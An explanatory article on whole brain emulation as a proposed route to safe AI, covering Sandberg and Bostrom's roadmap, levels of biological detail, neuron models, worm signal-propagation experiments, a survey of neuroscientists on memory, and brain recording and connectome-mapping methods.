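# Whole brain emulation as a route to safe artificial minds: the research it needs and what psychology contributes

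## What whole brain emulation is and why it was proposed as a path to safe AI

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading in popular writing, is the proposed copying of a particular brain into a computer program that behaves as the brain did, through the same internal processes. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reminded readers in September that no one has uploaded a fly, after viral videos appeared to show a fly's wiring diagram playing computer games.

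*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of whole brain emulation. Many of them want to know how circuits of cells produce memory and decisions, or to try out treatments for brain disorders on a model first. Some also work on it because they think a copied human mind might be safer than the artificial intelligence (AI) that companies now train, since it would start out with human values.

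### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Brains process information mainly with nerve cells, or neurons. When a neuron receives enough input, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its branches to other neurons. Neurons signal to each other at junctions called synapses, which differ in strength and can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

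A connectome is static, so a working model also needs forward dynamics, which describe how neurons respond to their inputs over milliseconds to seconds. To learn, the model needs update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to years, a process called plasticity. Brains also use neuromodulation, in which slower chemical signals such as dopamine alter how whole circuits behave.

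### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator reproduces the logic of an old games console's processor, memory and graphics system on a modern laptop, so that the original games run as they always did. The 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* contrasts this with a weather forecast, which is accurate for a few days and then drifts because its approximations are coarser than the processes in the atmosphere.

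Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that most later work starts from, drew the line this way: a simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. They also gave a formal version. Take a system whose state x changes step by step according to a rule f, given an input I, and whose output O depends on its state through a second rule g:

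x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from how the states are labelled.

A brain emulation probably cannot meet that definition exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulated person would then do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original would have done.

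Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) trained on one person's diary. It would learn the patterns of the text well enough to imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory from its stored trace, or report that there was none.

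This is a thought experiment, and nobody has run the second half of it. The reasoning is still strong, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about a much richer record, a recording of a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime. They estimated that it would contain under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a human brain has 10¹⁴ or more synaptic strengths. That is at most about two bits per synapse, and some of those bits would be needed to work out which neurons each synapse joins. Many different brains could therefore have produced the same recording. A model could still imitate the person well in situations the record covers, and Zanichelli and colleagues grant that the diary model could be convincing there.

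Even people in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a beginner's companion to the 2025 report, Schons calls large language models successful brain simulations. Some months later, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons denied that they are brain simulators, arguing that their architecture differs from the brain's. The earlier usage fits the definition better, since a simulation only has to match outputs.

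### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues first ask whether a model qualifies as an emulation at all, and they set a minimum standard for this, the "minimal brain emulation". A model that qualifies can still be a poor emulation, so they treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's activity and behaviour match those of the brain it copies, as a separate matter of degree. They rate models on seven biological dimensions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, lists what the minimum standard requires.

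| Dimension | Minimal brain emulation | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | Approximately all of the brain's | Approximately the whole body's |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | Accurate connectome, down to synapses |
| Cell types | Some diversity | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Model of each neuron | At least a "point neuron", which ignores the cell's shape | A neuron divided into compartments |
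| Timing | Fast enough to follow spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | No requirement listed | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | No requirement listed | Several interacting systems with feedback |

A model could therefore pass even if its synapses were permanently fixed. Such a frozen emulation would have forward dynamics but no update rules, so it could respond but never learn. A frozen copy of a person might follow a conversation while neural activity kept circulating, but it would form no lasting memory of the conversation.

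Schons, who led the project, sets a higher standard in the solo essay, arguing that any viable emulation must include plasticity, hormones or other modulatory systems, and some non-neuronal cells. The guide's "biologically faithful" standard also requires a virtual body. The lower standard is useful for sorting today's models of worms and insects, but the higher one is the relevant test for anyone who hopes to create a working human mind.

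"Whole brain" also needs a definition. In the report, Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the target brain's neurons, while the website requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% rule, a human emulation could omit 8.6 billion neurons. Neither definition specifies which neurons can be left out. Dopamine-releasing cells make up far less than 5% of the brain's neurons, so a model could meet either definition without them.

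### Origins of the idea

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones. Science fiction writers took it up, including Arthur C. Clarke in *The City and the Stars* (1956), and philosophers used it in thought experiments about consciousness and identity. Ralph Merkle published the first careful technical analysis in 1989. He worked out what it would take to trace the cellular wiring of a human brain with electron microscopes and image-analysis software, and predicted that a complete analysis of that wiring was only a few decades away. Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* introduced a wider public to a technical scenario in which software takes over from a conscious brain one neuron at a time. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson asked how workers who could be copied would affect an economy.

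In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing to a two-day workshop that led to the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to make a speculative subject more rigorous, so they set out the technologies that emulation would need, the assumptions it rests on and the uncertainties that experiments could reduce. Ethics and personal identity were left for later.

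They wanted to pursue emulation because it could help people understand the brain, copyable minds would affect the economy, people might be backed up, and it might shed light on old questions in philosophy, but they did not list making AI safe as a reason. Their introduction mentioned AI mainly as a contrast, because they thought emulation had a well-defined goal while nobody could measure how far off AI was. AI then advanced faster than emulation. By late 2025, when no one had a convincing digital worm, Schons wrote that language models had passed humans on many cognitive tasks.

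The roadmap's most influential hypothesis is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how intelligence arises from those parts. Sandberg and Bostrom qualified this themselves, since someone has to know which data matter (the choice of biological detail is a problem in its own right) and recognise whether the result is working.

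They also ranked degrees of success. A modest emulation would show brain-like activity such as sleeping and waking states. A better one would produce the full range of behaviour typical of its species, including learning. A still better one would be recognisable as a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. The highest degrees were filling a person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original, which they judged too poorly understood to analyse. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many brains. This matters for any argument about values, because a generic emulation would not be a copy of someone whose character people already know.

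### The three capabilities

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scans and simulating the result. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and modelling it with a body. The new element is recording, which is useful because researchers can't tell from the wiring alone how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds.

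Researchers have to record neural activity in a living brain, which they do with electrodes or with proteins that light up when a neuron is active. In some experiments they also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what the rest of the network does. Mapping the neurons requires a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically and cut into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. They image each section, then software traces every neuron from one image to the next and people correct its mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a scan that left the brain intact was unlikely to be feasible, so the first person copied would presumably be someone who had died.

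Modellers then build a network with the mapped wiring and tune it until it reproduces the recorded activity. They test it on recordings they did not use for tuning. They also connect it to a simulated or robotic body, a step called embodiment, and compare its behaviour with the animal's. A mismatch shows that something is missing from the data or the model, so the experimenters go back and take better measurements.

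### The safety proposal

Interest in emulation as a safety measure revived when AI progress sped up. In May 2023 some thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire for the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation would take a long time, while guesses about when human-level AI would arrive varied widely. By 2023 many people expected it sooner, and the organisers wanted to know whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. Schons began working on emulation for much the same reason, but has become less certain of it given the pace of AI.

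Developers of language models begin with a program whose parameters are random, and must then engineer its alignment, which means getting its aims to match what people want. Under the proposal, an emulation would inherit its alignment from the person it copies. Whatever leads that person to care about others, keep promises or recoil from cruelty has some basis in the structure of the brain, so a faithful enough copy would have it as well. Nobody would need to write human values down or find where in the brain they lie. If emulations arrived early enough, the world would have human-like software minds to rely on when less familiar kinds of AI became powerful. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes a related hope, that emulation could multiply the thinking of trusted humans during a critical period.

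### Why psychology enters

A wiring diagram cannot by itself show whether the resulting mind is sound, so someone has to test the emulation. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) use functional tests to guide decisions about how exact a copy has to be. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns that behaviour can look right for the wrong reasons, so testers must also check internal activity and, in a copy of an individual, that individual's memories. Cognitive psychologists have long experience with the behavioural side of this problem. They design tasks that separate two ways of reaching the same answer, which in the diary example are remembering an event and guessing plausibly about it.

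Children acquire much of their moral sense over years of living with other people, so the values an emulation inherits would depend on the life of the person whose brain was copied, as well as on their species. Developmental psychology, which studies this process, may also offer ideas to people trying to form values in artificial minds that aren't copied from a person.

Clinical psychology is relevant because an emulation could become mentally ill. A faithful copy of a human brain would inherit its vulnerability to depression, delusion and addiction, and a slightly inaccurate copy might develop disorders that no clinician has seen.

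## Deciding how much of the brain's biology to copy

Researchers who want to emulate a brain must first decide which parts of its biology to include in the model. That decision determines what the microscopes have to detect, and it is hard to reverse because scanning at high resolution destroys the brain. A team that realised after scanning that it also needed the location of a certain protein would have to start again with another brain.

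Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has scale separation, meaning that there is a level below which the details stop mattering. Computer chips have this property, so engineers can emulate a chip's logic with ones and zeros and ignore the exact currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies alter large ones, so a modeller has to include every scale. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like the fluid at every scale. Nobody knows yet whether the brain has a level below which details stop mattering, or where it lies.

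### The ladder of levels

John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 Oxford workshop, proposed a ranking of possible models by detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels and roughly estimated the memory and computing speed needed to emulate a human brain at most of those levels.

| Level | What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Abstract information processing | No estimate | No estimate |
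| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
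| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins join together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes sit | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate | No estimate |

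Level 5 needs barely more memory than level 4 but ten thousand times as much computing power, because the program has to simulate currents inside about 10¹⁵ pieces of neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

A level 1 model, at the top of the ladder, would run on modest hardware, but its designers would have to understand how the brain thinks. Models near the bottom need less theory and far more data. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider how studying brains could make AI safer. They expect detailed biophysical simulation to take many years and waste computing power, but they also warn that a purely abstract model could omit whatever makes human behaviour robust.

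In an informal poll by the workshop's organisers, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about abstract models, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what distinguishes one individual from another, but that a full account of what synapses and ion channels compute would probably need level 6 or lower.

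For levels 4 to 6, the participants agreed on a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be under 50 nanometres wide. A level 5 model also requires data on which ion channels each stretch of membrane contains. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes reveal very little about channels or receptors, so a scan could show every synapse in a brain and still lack the data for level 5.

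Koene, who also took part in the workshop, later criticized the white paper behind the roadmap for concentrating on structure. In *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene argued that the white paper never explicitly addressed system identification, the process of working out the rules of an unknown "black box" from its behavior. Koene believes nobody can settle the level of detail an emulation needs without doing that first.

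### Point neurons, ion channels and compartments

The simplest neuron model that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, with a single voltage, V, for the whole cell:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

I is the current arriving from other neurons and R is the membrane's resistance. Without input, V leaks back to its resting value V_rest at a speed set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V.

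Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, V_rest is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts, R is 100 megaohms and I is a steady 0.25 nanoamperes. R × I is then 25 millivolts. If V is now −60 millivolts, it changes at a rate of

dV/dt = [−(−60 + 70) + 25] / 20 = 0.75 millivolts per millisecond

One millisecond later V is −59.25 millivolts, and the computer repeats the calculation from that value. V crosses the threshold after about 22 milliseconds. If it then resets to −70 millivolts and the current stays on, the neuron fires about 31 times a second.

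In this model the spike is a rule that the programmer adds by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model in 1952 in which spikes arise from the flow of sodium and potassium ions:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which current through that channel reverses direction. The letters m, h and n stand for gates that open and close as the voltage changes, and each has its own equation. A modeller can lower g_Na to imitate a drug that blocks sodium channels, but the integrate-and-fire equation has no term for sodium conductance.

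Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. An integrate-and-fire model uses 5 operations per simulated millisecond and can reproduce 3 of the firing features on his list, while a Hodgkin-Huxley model uses 1,200 and can reproduce 19. Izhikevich's own model can reproduce 21 with 13 operations, but it copies the pattern of spikes without representing the ion channels that produce them. It would be a very good choice for emulation if the rest of the brain responded only to spike patterns.

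Neither equation accounts for a neuron's shape. A multi-compartment model does so by dividing the neuron into short segments, each with its own voltage (often with Hodgkin-Huxley channels), and letting current flow between neighbours. A neuron modelled in full may need about 10,000 segments. The argument for this detail is that dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, can combine signals in ways a single voltage cannot reproduce, so that one cell acts like a small network. However, a 2006 review cited by Sandberg and Bostrom found that models with only a few compartments could perform most of the computations known to be biologically relevant. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that simplified neurons were also enough to predict many responses in the fly's motion-detecting circuits.

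A more detailed model has more parameters to measure, and spike recordings may not be enough to determine them. Quite different mixtures of ion channels can produce similar spikes, which *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* calls neuronal degeneracy. A modeller could therefore match a neuron's spikes perfectly with the wrong mixture of channels. The error might show only when a neuromodulator or a drug acted on those channels and the model responded differently from the cell.

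### Forward dynamics and update rules

All three kinds of model describe forward dynamics. Ion channels open within about a tenth of a millisecond, and a spike is over in a few milliseconds. A synapse that is used repeatedly may become temporarily weaker or stronger over tens of milliseconds to seconds, which a modeller can represent with one to three extra variables per synapse.

Update rules cover the slower changes. Lasting changes in synaptic strength, and the changes in gene expression that help sustain them, develop over minutes to hours. Dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that carry many synapses, can appear or vanish within hours to days, and whole branches grow and retract over months. These slow changes depend on fast events, because at some synapses a shift of under 5 milliseconds that reverses the order of two spikes decides whether the connection strengthens or weakens.

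An experimenter can study forward dynamics by repeatedly stimulating the same living neuron and recording its response. To learn an update rule, the experimenter needs to know a synapse's state before and after a change, and everything that reached it in between. Mapping every synapse requires dead tissue, so microscopes can image each one only once, and a single image cannot show how the synapse was changing.

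Some methods partly avoid this problem. Researchers can use light microscopes to follow a small number of spines in a living animal for months, but the images don't reveal the full molecular state of those synapses. They can also grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in the same way and fix different batches at different times, but they are then comparing different cells, in conditions unlike those in a brain.

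It is also unclear how complicated the rules of synaptic plasticity are. Biologists have identified about 200 chemical species involved in it, although many may be backups for one another. Some modellers give each synapse a single changeable number, while others track more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom think one number is very likely too few and that a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters have observed.

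A frozen emulation avoids the problem by leaving out the update rules. It could still see, speak and recall whatever its wiring already stored. But Sandberg and Bostrom compare a mind without any synaptic change to a severely confused patient with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories.

With its brain frozen, such an emulation could also never adapt to its new circumstances. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a newly started emulation to need practice with an unfamiliar body. Even an emulation that could adapt might be close to paralysed for months of its own time if its builders attached a generic spinal cord, because its brain would have to adjust.

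Freezing learning may do little harm in an experiment that lasts seconds, but it is still an approximation. A programmer can separate the equations for firing from those for learning in simple models, but in realistic models the voltage and calcium at a synapse affect both processes.

### The disputed ingredients

Which biological details an emulation needs is a central unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Some of the disputed details are fairly easy to add once someone has measured them. Gap junctions, for example, are channels that let current pass directly between neurons. Modellers know how to include them, although doing so makes a simulation considerably slower.

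Receptors are harder to deal with, because the same transmitter can excite one neuron and inhibit another, depending on each neuron's receptors. So two synapses could look alike under an electron microscope but have opposite effects.

The case for copying glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, is weaker. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia and affect nearby neurons, and glia can excite or inhibit neurons by releasing transmitters. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it "possible" that an emulation would need them. If it did, storage requirements would grow at least tenfold, but computing requirements would grow less because glial signals take seconds.

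The case for simulating gene expression is stronger the longer the emulation has to run. To make long-term changes to their synapses, neurons need to change which genes they use, and gene activity also drives the daily rhythm of sleep and waking. No one knows whether a model can imitate these effects without simulating the genes.

Neuropeptides have the best experimental case for inclusion in an emulation. These small, protein-like signals can drift through the fluid between cells and act on neurons that have no synapse from the sender. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene expression to map where neuropeptides and monoamines, such as dopamine, could travel in the worm. Most of the routes lay outside the synaptic wiring. The map showed which neurons were able to send and receive these signals, but not whether they actually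 did.

### What the wiring leaves open

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time, usually 30 seconds apart, and watched the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 showed a reliable response by a strict statistical test.

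Biologists have had a wiring diagram of this worm since 1986, so Randi and colleagues could compare their measurements with a simulation built from it. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other. But the simulation's R², a score on which 1 is a perfect fit, was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. The team then adjusted the strength and sign of the existing connections to fit the measurements. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong synaptic strengths could not be the whole explanation.

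They next tested 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and monoamines. The wiring diagram predicted these worms' activity somewhat better than that of normal worms, as expected if the missing signals normally travel outside the wiring. Fifty-three pairs of neurons had a functional connection in normal worms but none in the mutants. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it strongly affected three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. Some of these signals arrived in under a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

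This result calls for caution, partly because the engineered worms were held still during recording, and when free they crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also explain some of the mismatch, but not all of it, because many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse showed no functional connection when the team measured them directly. A bigger doubt is whether the result applies to people. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which suits an animal a millimetre long, and Randi and colleagues suggest that distance may weaken or slow such signals in larger brains.

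Even in a brain with no hidden signals, a connectome might not show whether a neuron will fire, because that also depends on the neuron's resistance. The integrate-and-fire neuron above fired 31 times a second with a resistance of 100 megaohms. With 60 megaohms and the same input, its voltage would level off at −55 millivolts, so it would never fire.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a mathematical theory of this uncertainty. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes the set-up, in which a "teacher" network stands in for the real brain and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron properties learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connectome was often not enough to determine what the network did, even when the network had a specific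 task to perform. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to a talk abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific seminars.

This is encouraging for larger brains, where recording every neuron may never be practical. But the student began with every connection the teacher had. The worm simulation lacked some of the routes that signals take in the real worm, and it remained inaccurate even after being fitted to recordings from nearly every neuron in the head. A few recordings can fill in unknown neuron properties only if the model already contains the right kinds of signal. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, so they want more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off.

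### What neuroscientists think memories are made of

A copy of a particular person has to be detailed enough to include that person's memories. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) found that most studies supported a role for synapses in storing memories but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Other researchers had already declared a "clear consensus" that memories are stored in groups of synapses.

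In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) checked whether that consensus existed. They surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, and 230 finished the questionnaire. Of the 312, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, or related topics. The other 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

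About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than in molecular or subcellular details. They were much more divided on whether someone could in principle read a specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain that included its molecules, with 46% agreeing and 32% disagreeing. They also disagreed about how detailed the snapshot would have to be. Most thought it could leave out the atomic details of molecules, but a majority thought it would have to include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which is much finer detail than a wiring diagram contains.

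The survey's respondents also considered a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and stored at very low temperature, assuming the procedure had gone perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that at least some memories could still be decoded, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people may have held that view. The median estimate for a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40% if researchers had the preserved brain and general data from the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that individual's brain cells. This increase fits the evidence that some properties cannot be inferred from structure alone.

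Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are medians, and respondents could pick only from a fixed list of years. The list had no options between 2095 and 2125, so the human date is less precise than it looks.

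Only 12% of the engram researchers and 7% of the conference group replied to the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to finish it. One of the three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation, though the invitation described the survey only as one about the neuroscience of memory. In written comments, some respondents called their answers "wild speculation". Respondents who rated themselves more expert in memory did not give clearly different estimates of whether memories could be decoded from a preserved brain.

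A poll can show whether researchers agree on how brains store memories, but not whether they are right. Here they disagree enough that nobody planning a scan should treat it as settled that synapses alone store memories. The forecast dates deserve less weight because they depend on future funding and technology as well as on biology.

### Finding the right level by experiment

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible of a small system and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a similar "detail-first" programme in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Modellers could then remove a component such as neuropeptides from the model and see what goes wrong. Researchers would need to check the results in mammals, whose larger brains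 may rely on different signals.

The first emulations may have to be more detailed than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely omit. That favours scanning methods that capture molecules as well as wiring, even if the finished model uses only some of the data.

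## Mapping a brain's wiring and recording its activity

Researchers who want both the wiring and the activity of the same brain have to record the activity first, because mapping the wiring destroys the tissue.

### Recording and perturbing the living brain

Electrodes are the fastest recording tool. A probe such as Neuropixels, a thin needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites, records individual spikes with millisecond precision from hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Inserting the needle damages tissue, and Schons points out that it is hard to tell which neuron produced which signal. This is a serious drawback for emulation because a modeller has to match each recording to a cell in the wiring diagram.

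Calcium imaging covers far more cells and shows where each one is. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so experimenters engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows in response to calcium, and film the glow through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex. But the glow changes much more slowly than a spike, and recordings of large volumes often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, so experimenters usually can't separate one spike from the next.

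Voltage imaging could combine the strengths of the two methods. It uses proteins whose brightness changes with a neuron's voltage, so a fast enough microscope can show single spikes. The signals are weak, and the recordings so far are short. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that imaged 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish, up to a third of its brain, more than 200 times a second.

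Zebrafish larvae are good subjects because they are transparent and breathe through their skin for about two weeks, so experimenters can hold them in gel without anaesthetic. Even so, improving one aspect of a recording tends to make another worse. The ZAPBench dataset covers more than 70,000 neurons in one larva, but each was measured only about once a second. Recordings like this use a microscope that shines visible light, which the fish can see, and this can interfere with experiments on vision. Two-photon microscopes avoid that problem by using infrared light, but they have reached only about 52,000 neurons at the same speed. Another microscope captured more than 25 images a second, but of only about 6,000 neurons.

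Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough speed to detect single spikes. Even in the worm, the best recordings cover about half of the 300 neurons. A crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its cells. The recordings are also brief. In one large set, each worm was recorded for 16 minutes, though worms live about two weeks.

The gap is much larger in mammals. Sampling all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical recordings sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, which produces 20 million measurements a second. That rate would have to increase 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human.

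Experimenters find out which neurons drive which others by switching neurons on or off with light, a method called optogenetics. Randi and colleagues did this neuron by neuron in the worm's head. In 2023 another group proposed working out the input-output rules of every neuron in the worm, and expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments. In zebrafish, most experimenters still stimulate whole regions because they cannot reliably stimulate just one neuron.

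Chemical signals are even harder to follow. In zebrafish, biologists can track several common transmitters, including glutamate and dopamine, with glowing sensors. But they have no sensors for most of the 100 or more neuropeptides in the zebrafish brain, although the worm experiments suggest that such signals can matter a lot.

### Fixing, cutting and imaging the brain

After the last recording, technicians kill the animal and fix its brain with chemicals that lock the proteins in place before the tissue decays. They then have to choose a way to see structures tens of nanometres wide.

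Electron microscopy is the established method for mapping a brain's wiring. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into sections about 30 nanometres thick and scan each one with an electron beam. One millimetre of brain yields about 33,000 sections, and if a technician loses several in a row, the thinnest fibres may be impossible to follow across the gap. The images show membranes and synapses in fine detail, but only in shades of grey.

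Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger instead. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, so it is far too coarse for tracing nerve fibres. Technicians therefore soak the tissue in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel and add water. If the gel swells 16-fold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. The volume grows 4,096-fold, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about 4,900 litres of gel. In practice, technicians would cut the brain into small blocks first.

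Expansion is attractive mainly because technicians can label particular proteins, such as one type of receptor, with fluorescent antibodies. They can label four to six proteins in one pass, and up to about 20 by washing the tissue and staining it again. This would supply much of the molecular information that electron microscopes miss. But the gel can swell unevenly and distort the tissue, and the treatment is difficult in some animals. The worm's tough outer layer, for example, often keeps the labels out.

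Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion methods have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, which is enough to trace every neuron in a sample. Separate, much faster systems have imaged entire mouse brains at lower resolution. In 2025 no system combined that resolution with that speed, and nearly all existing connectomes came from electron microscopes. The case for using expansion on large brains therefore depends on engineers achieving both in one system.

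X-ray microscopes may become a third option. They can image much thicker pieces of tissue, which would mean less cutting, and they have resolved individual synapses under special laboratory conditions.

### Tracing neurons, correcting errors and labelling molecules

Software first aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume, then identifies which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to which neuron. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a widely used approach from their team at Google, the flood-filling network. This neural network starts at one voxel and spreads outwards, adding the other voxels it classifies as part of the same object.

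The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces, so the map loses some of that neuron's connections, and sometimes merges two neurons into one, so the map gains connections that the brain never had. Proofreaders look through the images and correct both kinds of mistake. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, because mouse neurons are larger and branch more.

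Published totals support the figure for flies. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that mapping 166,700 neurons took the equivalent of 44 years of human work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron.

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, cuts the human work about 80-fold, according to Schons. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it could recognize what real neurons look like. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting shape is and rejects unlikely ones. The method could work less well on diseased or unusual brains, whose neurons may not resemble the training examples.

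E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a random combination of marker proteins, which antibodies then reveal as a colour code. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, allow about a million combinations. If a fibre disappears in a damaged patch and one with the same code emerges on the other side, software can join them without a person's help. The neurons have to make these proteins themselves, so scientists must deliver the genes while the animal is alive. Using this method on a human brain would therefore require gene therapy throughout the brain before the person died.

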